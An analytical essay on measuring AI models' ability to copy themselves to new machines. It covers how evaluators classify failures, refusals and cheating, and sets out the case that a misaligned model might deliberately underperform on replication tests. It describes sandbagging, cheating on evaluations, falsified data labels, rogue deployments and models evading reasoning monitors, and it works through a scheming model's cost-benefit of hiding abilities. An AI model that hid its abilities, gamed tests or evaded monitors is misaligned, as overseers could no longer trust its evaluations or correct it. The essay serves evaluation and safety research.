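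Large differences between repeated runs of the same task are also suspicious. METR's example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The instructions may have two reasonable readings, the agent may crash now and then, or a lucky guess may earn most of the points. If the agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks.

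Excluding or repeating runs that failed for spurious reasons removes obstacles, so it shouldn't lower the score. If the score is significantly lower afterwards, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. A developer hoping for a negative result has a motive to game it.

### Failures in a replication test

Some of the failures that evaluators see in replication tests are hard to place in METR's categories.

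A failure is usually spurious if the agent gives up with plenty of budget left or attempts an easier version of the task. OpenAI's o3-mini did the latter when it installed an easier model than Mistral 7B. If the agent had tokens left, METR's procedure would have required OpenAI to fix the problem and try again. Dropping one approach too quickly is a tradeoff, because a model that never drops an approach will waste its budget on bad ones.

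Evaluators normally treat a crashed server as a bug and rerun the task, but the agent may have caused the crash. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agents that flooded a target server until it went down instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one benchmark, the scorer accepted such an attack as a solution. If an agent crashes a server it needs during a replication test, that is the agent's mistake, and a rerun would hide it.

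METR also classes it as a bug when a service blocks the agent for bot-like behaviour, because the people who set the task's difficulty never faced that obstacle. This rule doesn't suit replication very well, since real cloud providers try to keep bots out and an agent acting alone has to get past them. The failure is spurious if the evaluator's mock provider blocks anything that types faster than a person, but it should count as a real limit if the provider's checks resemble those of a real company, at least for a claim about a model that has no human help.

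Losing track of a long task is the clearest candidate for a real failure. METR's list of real failures includes forgetting the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the run. The evaluator should still check whether that information was in the text the model received. If the scaffold had already deleted a password the agent needed, for example, METR would call the failure a tradeoff, since keeping everything would fill the context. Evaluators would probably also count a deliberate failure as real if it looked like an honest mistake.

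METR counts frequent repetition of the same unhelpful action as a spurious failure, so the loops Pan and colleagues note in early tests may be weaker evidence against a model's ability to replicate than they seemed.

### Why a refusal says little about ability

An agent that refuses to copy its weights usually does so before reaching any difficult step, so the log shows how it responded to the request but not whether it could have moved the file or started the copy. The refusal is relevant to claims about what the model will do for customers, but hardly to claims about what it could do for someone who steals it, because a thief can train the model not to refuse.

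Refusals can affect a large part of an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 runs by nine models on cybersecurity tasks. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. It mostly refused by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times over 710 runs. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

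Other models in the study refused less openly. They made an attempt, then declared the task impossible, asked for help or wrote instructions for the user to follow. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, found that a search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals. They used another language model to label logs as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. Its labels were 99% accurate on 400 samples, judged against only one researcher's answers.

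Dubois and colleagues then widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task and claim it is unsolvable. The wider definition catches some agents that could have carried on, but it may also catch agents that aren't capable of the task or have been given a broken one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* mentions a cyber task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the task has a solution, then rerun it and tell the agent that it can be solved.

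It is better to exclude refused runs from the total, as Air and colleagues did in the Palisade study, than to count them as failures. This works well if the model refuses more or less at random, but if it refuses mostly when it is about to copy the weights, the remaining runs may not be typical.

A more direct solution is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least this much access, with no extra safeguards running during the test. In June, METR (2026) had access to a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR does not define "railfree", but it presumably means something similar.

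If no such version exists, an evaluator with the right access can use light fine-tuning instead. Either version may differ from the released model in other ways, because fine-tuning can damage unrelated skills and a helpful-only model may come from an earlier stage of training. It's worth running the released model and its substitute on harmless server tasks first. If the substitute does noticeably worse, its failure to replicate may be weak evidence of what the released model can do.

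The evaluator can also rewrite the replication task as ordinary work, such as moving an unrelated open model to a second machine and starting it there. If the tested model completes that version but refuses the original, a lack of technical skill probably didn't cause the failure.

### Forty failed runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an end-to-end replication test 40 times and every run fails. The evaluator reads the logs, makes the repairs METR allows, and gets the results below. The numbers are invented.

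| What happened | Runs | Kind of failure | What the evaluator does | Successes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to copy the weights | 12 | Spurious | Reruns with a helpful-only version | 3 |
| Gave up with most of the budget left | 8 | Spurious | Adds a reminder and continues the run | 2 |
| Test server crashed by itself | 4 | Spurious | Reruns | 1 |
| Mock provider blocked fast typing | 3 | Spurious | Fixes the provider and reruns | 1 |
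| Spent all its tokens checking its work | 3 | Tradeoff | Lets it stand, after a fix that worked only on the development set | 0 |
| Forgot which machine held the weights | 7 | Real | Lets it stand | 0 |
| Could not diagnose a memory error | 3 | Real | Lets it stand | 0 |

The score is 0 out of 40 before sorting and 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, afterwards. A developer who had claimed, as in the Model X example, that the model would succeed at most 5% of the time would have reported a clear negative result from the first score, but the second score contradicts the claim.

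Other ways of handling the 27 spurious failures give very different scores. Counting them all as successes gives 67.5%, while discarding them gives 0 out of 13, which has to be zero because every original run failed. The evaluator should also read the 20 repaired runs that failed again, since some may have failed for another spurious reason.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol estimate

METR had a similar problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, because the model cheated. METR defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold.

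| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports three figures, the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

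A run in which the agent cheats is a bit like one in which it refuses, because the evaluator never sees whether the agent could have done the work as intended. Counting the run as either a failure or a success means assuming the answer. Discarding it avoids that assumption, but left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting estimate had a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

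The choice would matter for replication because setting up durable inference takes an expert more than 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail at a typical software task of that length if its horizon were 11.3 hours, and probably succeed if it were 71 hours.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which seems reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to the conclusion. To measure the time horizon better, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

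Cheating had mattered much less in November 2025, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for risks that included replication. It counted 14 of 385 runs as cheating and reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Treating those runs as successes raised the figure to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks as well raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. An evaluator can check a replication test the same way, by calculating the score under each defensible way of counting, and the result is inconclusive if the verdict changes.

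The problem is unlikely to go away. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### When the sorting is too generous

Sorting can also make a model look more capable than it is if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, as METR's *Resources* acknowledges. This error is easy to make because an agent may give up because it is stuck, and almost any mistake looks avoidable to someone who has read the whole log.

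Mislabeling a real limit as a refusal or a bug gives the agent an undeserved extra attempt. If an agent succeeds in 20% of fair attempts and the evaluator wrongly reruns every failure once, its score rises to 36%. Patching a run by hand can distort the score more, because whoever decides when to intervene may know which step comes next.

Reviewing only failed runs causes a similar bias. METR found the seven faulty tasks in the Codex-Max evaluation this way, and it called the method "a highly biased procedure" because nobody had searched the successful runs for errors that helped the model. Removing the tasks raised the horizons of both Codex-Max and GPT-5 by about 28%, so the comparison hardly changed.

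METR's rules make it harder to discount a success than a failure. An evaluator who suspects that a success was spurious should change and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug, or if a new trial with people shows that the task has become significantly easier. This asymmetry makes sense when a low score would justify lighter safeguards. But an inflated score may lead a developer to spend money guarding against an ability the model doesn't have. And if the evaluator can excuse every failure, no test can produce a negative result.

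Evaluators can remove some of this freedom by using the development set to decide which failures to patch. It would also help if the people who label the logs didn't know which verdict the evaluator expected, as Dubois and colleagues recommend for checking automated log readers. The labellers should also read a sample of the successful runs. All this takes a lot of work. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month, but outside evaluators often have less time than that with a model before its release.

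## Why a misaligned model might hide replication ability above others

METR's sorting procedure can miss a deliberate failure that looks like an honest mistake. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer wouldn't accept, might have a reason to fail this way. That reason applies to dangerous abilities in general but looks stronger for replication than for most. It also depends on assumptions that may be false. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which defines scheming as covert misalignment and counts sandbagging as an example, describes the assumptions behind worries about scheming as unproven.

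### The argument

The case for hiding replication ability has five premises:

1. The model has aims that its developer wouldn't accept, and they extend beyond the task it is working on.
2. It can recognise a replication test.
3. It expects a high score to lead to tighter security, retraining or a decision not to release it.
4. Replication would let it survive those measures.
5. Failing the test costs it little or no reward in training.

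If all five are true, the model serves its aims best by failing replication tests and working normally at everything else. This conclusion also depends on the model being able to replicate and knowing that it can. Carlsmith notes in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023) that a model might have an ability without knowing it.

The premise about reward comes from Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Using autonomous replication as an example, Hubinger notes that most evaluations give the model a task without first training it on that task. Nothing then penalises a wrong answer, so a model that detects the test can choose its answers to create a particular impression. Hubinger thought such tests would become untrustworthy as models advanced and that regulators probably shouldn't build rules around them.

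### How replication differs from coding

A model's developer trains it on coding and customers want good code, so deliberately writing bad code leads to more training or a replacement. But a low replication score usually pleases the developer, who has no product that better replication would improve.

A misaligned model might have reason to hide any dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But replication would also protect the model directly. Retraining and shutdown affect only the copies the developer controls, so a copy on someone else's machine would keep its old weights and aims.

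Replication is also an exception to Carlsmith's observation that an evaluation should be accurate if the worry is misuse by people who are no better than the evaluators at getting the model to perform. A model that holds back for the evaluators would presumably hold back for those people too. But a thief who wants the model to spread is offering it what it was hiding its ability to get, so it might fail for the evaluators and then cooperate with the thief.

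Selective hiding, where a model holds back on one ability but performs normally on others, would be hard to notice from general benchmarks, because a model that codes well and answers science questions well looks as if it is trying. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their general performance. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks. When the underperformance depended on context, the models' scores on other tasks stayed the same or improved. The researchers caused the behaviour in both experiments, so the results show that selective hiding is possible but not that a model would choose it.

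### Whether models have such aims

Only some kinds of misaligned model would have this motive. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith contrasts schemers with models that want only the reward for the current task. He imagines asking a model to make a blue banana appear on a computer's screen, which it can do only by hacking in. If success earns the highest reward, a model that wants only reward will do this when it can. A schemer has longer-term aims and may give up the reward to keep its hacking ability secret.

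The evidence from 2026 looks more like reward-seeking. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that training encourages models to try aggressively to convince people that they have solved a problem. A model with that habit would be more likely to fake passing a replication test than to fake failing one. OpenAI's o3-mini did something like this in the runs that OpenAI declined to count as passes.

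This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but weaker evidence that no model is scheming, because a competent schemer would try to leave no incidents to find. METR also let companies redact information and withdraw without announcement, although it said that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a model with the wrong aims will scheme only if it also realises that scheming would serve those aims and decides to do it. In January 2025, Clymer thought models were barely capable of such reasoning (*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research). Jang and colleagues found in April 2026 that frontier models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about their situation, but mostly lacked the tendency to act on that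 reasoning. This is less reassuring than inability would be, because a change in training might unintentionally create the tendency.

### Recognising the test

Replication tests are unusually easy to recognise because the prompt often tells the agent to copy itself, which few customers would ask for. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a FAR.AI talk, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation. In a separate experiment, a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, so recognising a test can change what a model does.

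Making the test more realistic may not help much. Hubinger argues that a model can assume every situation is a test until it sees something an evaluator couldn't have faked. The standard example, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is close to factoring it.

A model this cautious would be very hard to catch, but it might never use the ability it was hiding. Carlsmith notes that schemers who behave perfectly until an obvious chance to escape might do so much useful safety work in the meantime that the chance never comes.

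### What the model expects a high score to cause

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) write that developers widely use tests of dangerous abilities to trigger safety measures. A scheming model would therefore want to stay below the risk thresholds, Shlegeris and Stastny of Redwood Research explain in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), because crossing one could bring more scrutiny or prevent its deployment.

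The reason to hide replication ability has become weaker, because OpenAI no longer sets a threshold for it and other developers' policies have become less specific about it. A model that knew the current rules would have more reason to hide cyber ability or AI research skill, which still have thresholds at OpenAI.

A model may not know the current rules on replication. Much of what it read in training about replication tests probably dates from 2023 and 2024, when developers treated replication as a trigger for safeguards. It might also reasonably expect a company to react to a model that can copy itself, whatever the written policy says. The motive to hide replication ability depends on what the model believes, so a policy change alone doesn't rule it out. If a developer reintroduced a strict replication threshold, the test would matter more, and a scheming model that learned of the threshold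 would have a better reason to fail the test.

### Whether replication is the ability to protect

A model that wanted to avoid its developer's control could try to do so without leaving, by running copies of itself on the company's own computers, where the weights and GPUs already are. METR concluded that in early 2026, agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

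METR found that the models could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. A rogue deployment is easier to start inside the company, but the company owns the machines and can turn them off, which gives a model good reason to want a copy somewhere else. METR expects rogue deployments to become much more robust. If they do, the advantage of leaving will shrink.

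A misaligned model may gain more by hiding abilities other than replication. Shlegeris and Stastny argue that misaligned models have an incentive to do poor safety research, because good research would make their aims harder to achieve. They also imagine a model that finds an unknown vulnerability in Linux and keeps it secret so that it can take over its datacentre later. The vulnerability is easier to hide than replication ability, since the model only has to avoid mentioning one fact. Self-exfiltration is one of nine routes to catastrophe that METR's review lists as covered by an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Others include poor safety research and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company.

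These objections show that a model with something to hide wouldn't obviously hide its replication ability first, but it might still hide it. A model can hide more than one ability, and if a replication test required breaking into a server, a model hiding only its cyber skill would still get a lower replication score.

### The risk of getting caught

In a plain evaluation, a model loses no reward by hiding an ability, so the main downside is the risk of being caught. Carlsmith thinks this risk could be enough to deter schemers. If researchers caught a model hiding an ability, they could use the case to warn others and study in detail how the behaviour arose.

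Simple arithmetic shows what the decision depends on. Let *B* be what the model gains by hiding the ability unnoticed, *C* what it loses if someone notices, and *q* the chance that someone does, with gains and losses measured against simply showing the ability. Hiding is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qC*, or equivalently *q* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If discovery is four times as bad for the model as success is good, hiding the ability is worthwhile only if *q*, the chance of discovery, is below 20%. Suppose each test has an independent 5% chance of exposing the model. The total risk is about 19% after four tests and 23% after five, so a model that expected five tests would be better off showing the ability. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how repeated testing can deter a model from hiding an ability even when no single test is likely to expose it.

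The chance of being caught in any one test could be very small, though. A deliberately failed replication run looks like thousands of other failed runs, while a security flaw that a model plants in its developer's code stays there as evidence.

The model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal that it is sandbagging. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The models were also noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating adversaries than at engineering. Carlsmith adds that deception takes extra effort, because a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, while an honest person can remember what happened. In a replication run lasting hours, the agent would have to fail believably and avoid solving a similar problem later in the run. However, deciding to fail may take much less thought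 than failing convincingly, and a model might be able to make that decision without writing it down.

### Whether a gap would show

Replication consists largely of server administration and coding, which developers train models to do well. The LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes the argument that reinforcement learning should bring out most of a model's ability on the kinds of task it covers, so scores on those tasks roughly bound what the model could do elsewhere with better elicitation. By that reasoning, a model that reliably repairs servers but can't get its own weights running on one should attract suspicion.

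Clymer describes the resulting dilemma for a sandbagging model. If it holds back on only a few tasks, those scores look odd next to its others. If it holds back on many, it has to resist all the engineers trying to make it better at them, and training will probably remove the habit. He thinks a model can manage this dilemma more easily when nobody can predict how well it should do.

Replication success is only moderately predictable. In Pan and colleagues' results, general benchmark scores explain about half of the variation in replication rates, and in the Palisade study, success rose more than tenfold between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. With jumps that large, a model that scored 30% when it could have scored 80% might not look unusual.

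Replication succeeds only if every step does, so a sandbagging agent also needs to fail only one step, and it can choose one where honest agents often fail. GPT-5.1 usually took control of the target but almost never started a model server. Nothing suggests that it was sandbagging, but a sandbagging agent could have produced the same results. Component tests make this harder to sustain, because an agent that pretends it can't start a model server in the full run must also fail the separate test of that step, even though starting model servers is routine work that its developer may well have trained it to do.

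Hiding the ability to replicate only works if other models hide it too. If an earlier version has already shown that it can replicate, a later one that suddenly can't will stand out, so the first capable version and all its successors have to hide the ability. Similar models from other companies would have to fail as well. Carlsmith considers this kind of coordination a serious difficulty for sandbagging models, which can't be sure what people can already do with the help of other AI systems. If people can demonstrate the task, they can train the model on the demonstrations, so hiding the ability invites the retraining it was meant to avoid. People can certainly demonstrate how to copy a model to a new machine and start it, so hiding looks like a poor strategy for the routine steps of replication. An agent might still conceal an unusual way of getting hold of a machine.

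The strong results for Opus 4.6 are evidence against the argument, at least for that model. When Palisade asked it to replicate, it usually refused or succeeded. A model trying to hide the ability would rarely have done either, since refusals can prompt evaluators to test a version that doesn't refuse.

### Signs for and against

An evaluator can look for patterns that selective hiding would produce and ordinary weakness would not:

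| What to compare | Favours the argument | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication scores and scores on ordinary server work | Replication is far lower, and similar models show no such gap | The two rise together across versions and developers |
| The replication task and the same steps as routine work | The agent fails only when the task is to copy itself | It gets stuck at the same point in both |
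| Runs with different stated consequences | It does worse when a high score would bring retraining | It does equally well whatever the consequences |
| Reasoning before an avoidable mistake | It weighs what a high score would lead to | It shows ordinary technical confusion |
| Runs in which the agent was dishonest | It faked a failure | It faked a success |

A model may do worse at replication than at routine work for an innocent reason. Clymer notes that a model can retain an aversion to dangerous tasks, which would include copying itself, even after training meant to remove its refusals. Changing what the evaluator says will happen after the test helps to distinguish this aversion from deliberate hiding, because a simple aversion to copying shouldn't depend on the consequences. However, the model has to believe the evaluator, and Carlsmith warns that this may be difficult if people have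 tried to deceive it in other tests.

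## Whether models have underperformed on purpose

Researchers have produced some of the best-known cases of sandbagging by telling a model what a high score would lead to. In other experiments, they told the model to do badly. There is good evidence that models can underperform when asked to, some evidence that they will when a prompt gives them a reason, and very little evidence that they do so unprompted.

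### Models told to do badly

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to hide dangerous knowledge by directly instructing them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. One system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. A control prompt asked for correct answers. The model correctly answered questions under the control prompt that it got wrong under the other, which shows that it had the knowledge to answer them.

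The Shanghai AI Laboratory tried something harder, asking models to hit a particular low score. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers took 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and measured how 18 models normally did on them. They tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 21 settings in all. Then they asked for a series of target scores between 0% and 100%. If *A*(*t*) is the score a model gets when told to aim for *t*, one of their measures is the average of

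|*A*(*t*) − *t*|

over the targets below the model's normal score. A model that normally gets 90% and is told to get 30% is 60 points off if it ignores the instruction, and 10 points off if it gets 40%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Normal score | Average distance from lower targets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5% | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 90.5% | 13.4 |
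| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 86.0% | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 78.5% | 45.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.0% | 55.8 |

Some models could therefore lower their scores with fair precision by mid-2025. Others, such as QwQ-32B, may have largely ignored the request.

The laboratory's own figures don't support its conclusion that models which follow instructions better are easier to make underperform. Across the 21 settings, the correlation between a model's instruction-following score and its distance from the targets is only about 0.1. The laboratory also cites Llama 3.1 70B as an example of a model that was easy to suppress, although it missed its targets by more than most. The claim that closed models are more susceptible has slightly better support, since they missed by 27 points on average and open models by 35, but Claude Sonnet 4 is a clear exception.

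In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated these conclusions in version 1.5 of the same report. They tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for other risks but didn't rerun the sandbagging experiment.

The experiment didn't show sandbagging in the full sense, because the researchers asked for the low scores and the models had nothing to avoid.

### Models given a reason

In 2024 Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave a model a reason to underperform without instructing it to. They told the model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of questions right. The model scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from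 Apollo and OpenAI, set up a similar incentive with chemistry questions.

This setup is closer to what worries evaluators, because the model had to work out for itself that a low score would serve its goal. But that was the only inference it had to make, and it was fairly easy, since the experimenters supplied the goal and the rule about deployment.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers have read too much into such results. Their title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The results impressed the researchers until one of them, Herb Terrace, analysed the recordings systematically and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on AI scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and too much talk of what models want or understand.

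One objection to the 2024 experiment by van der Weij and colleagues is that a model told to answer wrongly may just be following instructions when it does so, as developers train models to do. The control condition shows that the instruction changed the model's answers, but not that the model had any strategy of its own.

They argue that when a model has two competing goals, as in the Apollo design, calling the result scheming or obedience depends on a theory of how models choose between goals, which researchers haven't stated. They imagine a model told to recommend one dessert and also informed that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, yet they consider this formally the same as many of the published scheming results. They also compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves offstage.

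They are right about the instructed cases, which show only that a model can underperform on purpose. The objection is weaker against the mathematics experiment because nobody asked the model to fail. A sceptic could reply that the rule about deployment was an obvious hint, and that the model did what the experimenters seemed to want. To help settle this, the researchers could add another control that keeps the 50% rule but gives the model a goal that deployment wouldn't serve. If the model still lowered its score, it was probably responding to the hint. If it lowered its score only when deployment mattered to its goal, it was reasoning about the consequences. The goal would still have come from a person, though.

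Even if Summerfield and colleagues are entirely right about instructed sandbagging, it still matters because an obedient model can mislead an evaluator. Taylor and colleagues, several of whom come from the same institute, point out that bad actors could train a model to defeat tests of dangerous abilities. A developer who wanted a negative replication result could do the same. Evaluators can rule out a hidden instruction by writing the whole prompt themselves, but the model could still have been trained to underperform.

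Summerfield and colleagues criticize the quality of the evidence for scheming, but they don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. Given their criticism, it makes sense to look at what models do when nobody gives them a reason to fail.

### Looking for unprompted cases

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes something fairly close to an unprompted case, from a three-day evaluation by Apollo. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

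Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra produced no false labels. At the original rate it would have falsified labels in about 34 runs, so the explanation almost certainly changed its behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison.

This is still not sandbagging on an ability test. Astra misrepresented data, but nothing suggests that it did so to seem unable to label the data correctly. Part of the worry about replication tests is that a model will do a task badly without being instructed to, and the result is evidence that this occasionally happens. It is not evidence for the other part of the worry, that a model will do badly in order to look weaker.

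The UK AI Security Institute also looked for sabotage. It gave Astra safety research to do inside a simulated AI company and found no instance of the model sabotaging the work unprompted. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. His worry is worth taking seriously because of his job, but it is an opinion, and the institute's result is evidence against it, at least for the small range of behaviours the institute tested.

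Anthropic searches its test logs for sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging or refusals. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained versions, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Sandbagging*, a page in an unofficial digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar check on that model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 403 transcripts from the final model and 597 biology transcripts from a helpful-only version, on a scale from 0 to 10, for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy.

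According to Zvi's summary, Anthropic reasons that a sandbagging model might not always mention what it was doing but probably wouldn't keep silent every time. Zvi doubts that this will last. Even if it does, searching for such mentions is much better at finding widespread sandbagging than sandbagging on one ability. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing its intention in each run it spoils, a sample with 100 spoiled runs has about a 63% chance of including at least one that reveals it. If the model spoils only replication runs, and the sample contains 20 of those, the chance is about 18%.

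A model could also underperform without planning to. Taylor and colleagues mention training that removes a model's open refusals but leaves it quietly doing worse on the same tasks, and shallow attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Either way, the model would score below its ability on a replication test, and its reasoning might show no intention to deceive because it had none.

Liu and colleagues found that other kinds of dishonesty can also appear by accident. When they fine-tuned four open models on ordinary data mixed with faulty medical answers, all four became substantially more dishonest under pressure, even when the faulty answers made up only 1% of the data. The researchers did not check whether the models also began to sandbag.

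### How much the lack of cases means

Finding few cases of unprompted sandbagging is reassuring only if someone would have noticed others. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models at the time might be unlikely to evade basic monitoring for sandbagging. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that assumption is no longer safe. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection, the model evaded even monitors built specifically to detect sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

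Most of the difficulty comes from the model's written reasoning, which monitors rely on to tell a deliberate failure from an honest one. OpenAI tested how well its models could follow instructions about the form or content of that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or thinking about something else entirely. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the success rates were:

| Model | Share of reasoning that followed the instruction |
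|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. In one test, just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write disproportionately little.

However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so a deception that requires a lot of reasoning should still leave traces. Most of these results also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra could hide sandbagging but not that it does.

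The lack of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging for Astra than it was for the models of 2024. Those models were much less able to control their reasoning, so if they had sandbagged regularly, somebody would probably have noticed it in their logs.

### How often models mention being tested

A model that is hiding an ability has to know when to hide it, and developers now publish figures on how often models remark in their reasoning that they may be in a test. They vary a great deal with the setting:

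| Setting | Model | Runs with a remark about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

OpenAI created the simulated work by taking 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and having each model continue them with imitation tools. The rate in the original work, which was done by a mixture of models, was 0.76%. Astra's rate is over ten times that, so it may have detected something artificial about the simulation. OpenAI considers another test of realism more informative, in which a judge model compared each simulated run with the original. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one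 42.6% of the time, and would pick a perfect imitation 50% of the time.

Because of the high rates in its own tests and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

Anthropic's models show a similar trend, though less clearly. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview that it was being tested, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result, but Anthropic seems confident that this result is wrong.

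Summerfield and colleagues criticised an earlier study of test awareness because it gave models other conversations to read and asked whether each came from an evaluation. A model can do this well without recognising its own situation, just as image software can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. The newer figures avoid this problem because they are based on what a model writes about the task it is doing. But they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and this gap is growing if models are writing less.

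A remark about being tested also doesn't mean that the model behaved differently. OpenAI checked this for misbehaviour by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, excluding every task on which either model had made such a remark. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks, so voiced awareness doesn't explain its better behaviour. An evaluator could similarly compare replication runs in which the agent mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. Equal success rates would be mild evidence against sandbagging. A lower rate in the runs that mentioned a test would be harder to interpret, because a struggling agent writes more and has more opportunities to bring the subject up.

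### No case from a replication test

None of the cases above comes from a replication test. The experiments with the clearest results used questions about general knowledge, mathematics or dangerous science. In its own testing up to late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen models sandbag only when instructed to. Liu and colleagues added a replication scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination, but those threats give the agent a reason to replicate rather than to fail on purpose.

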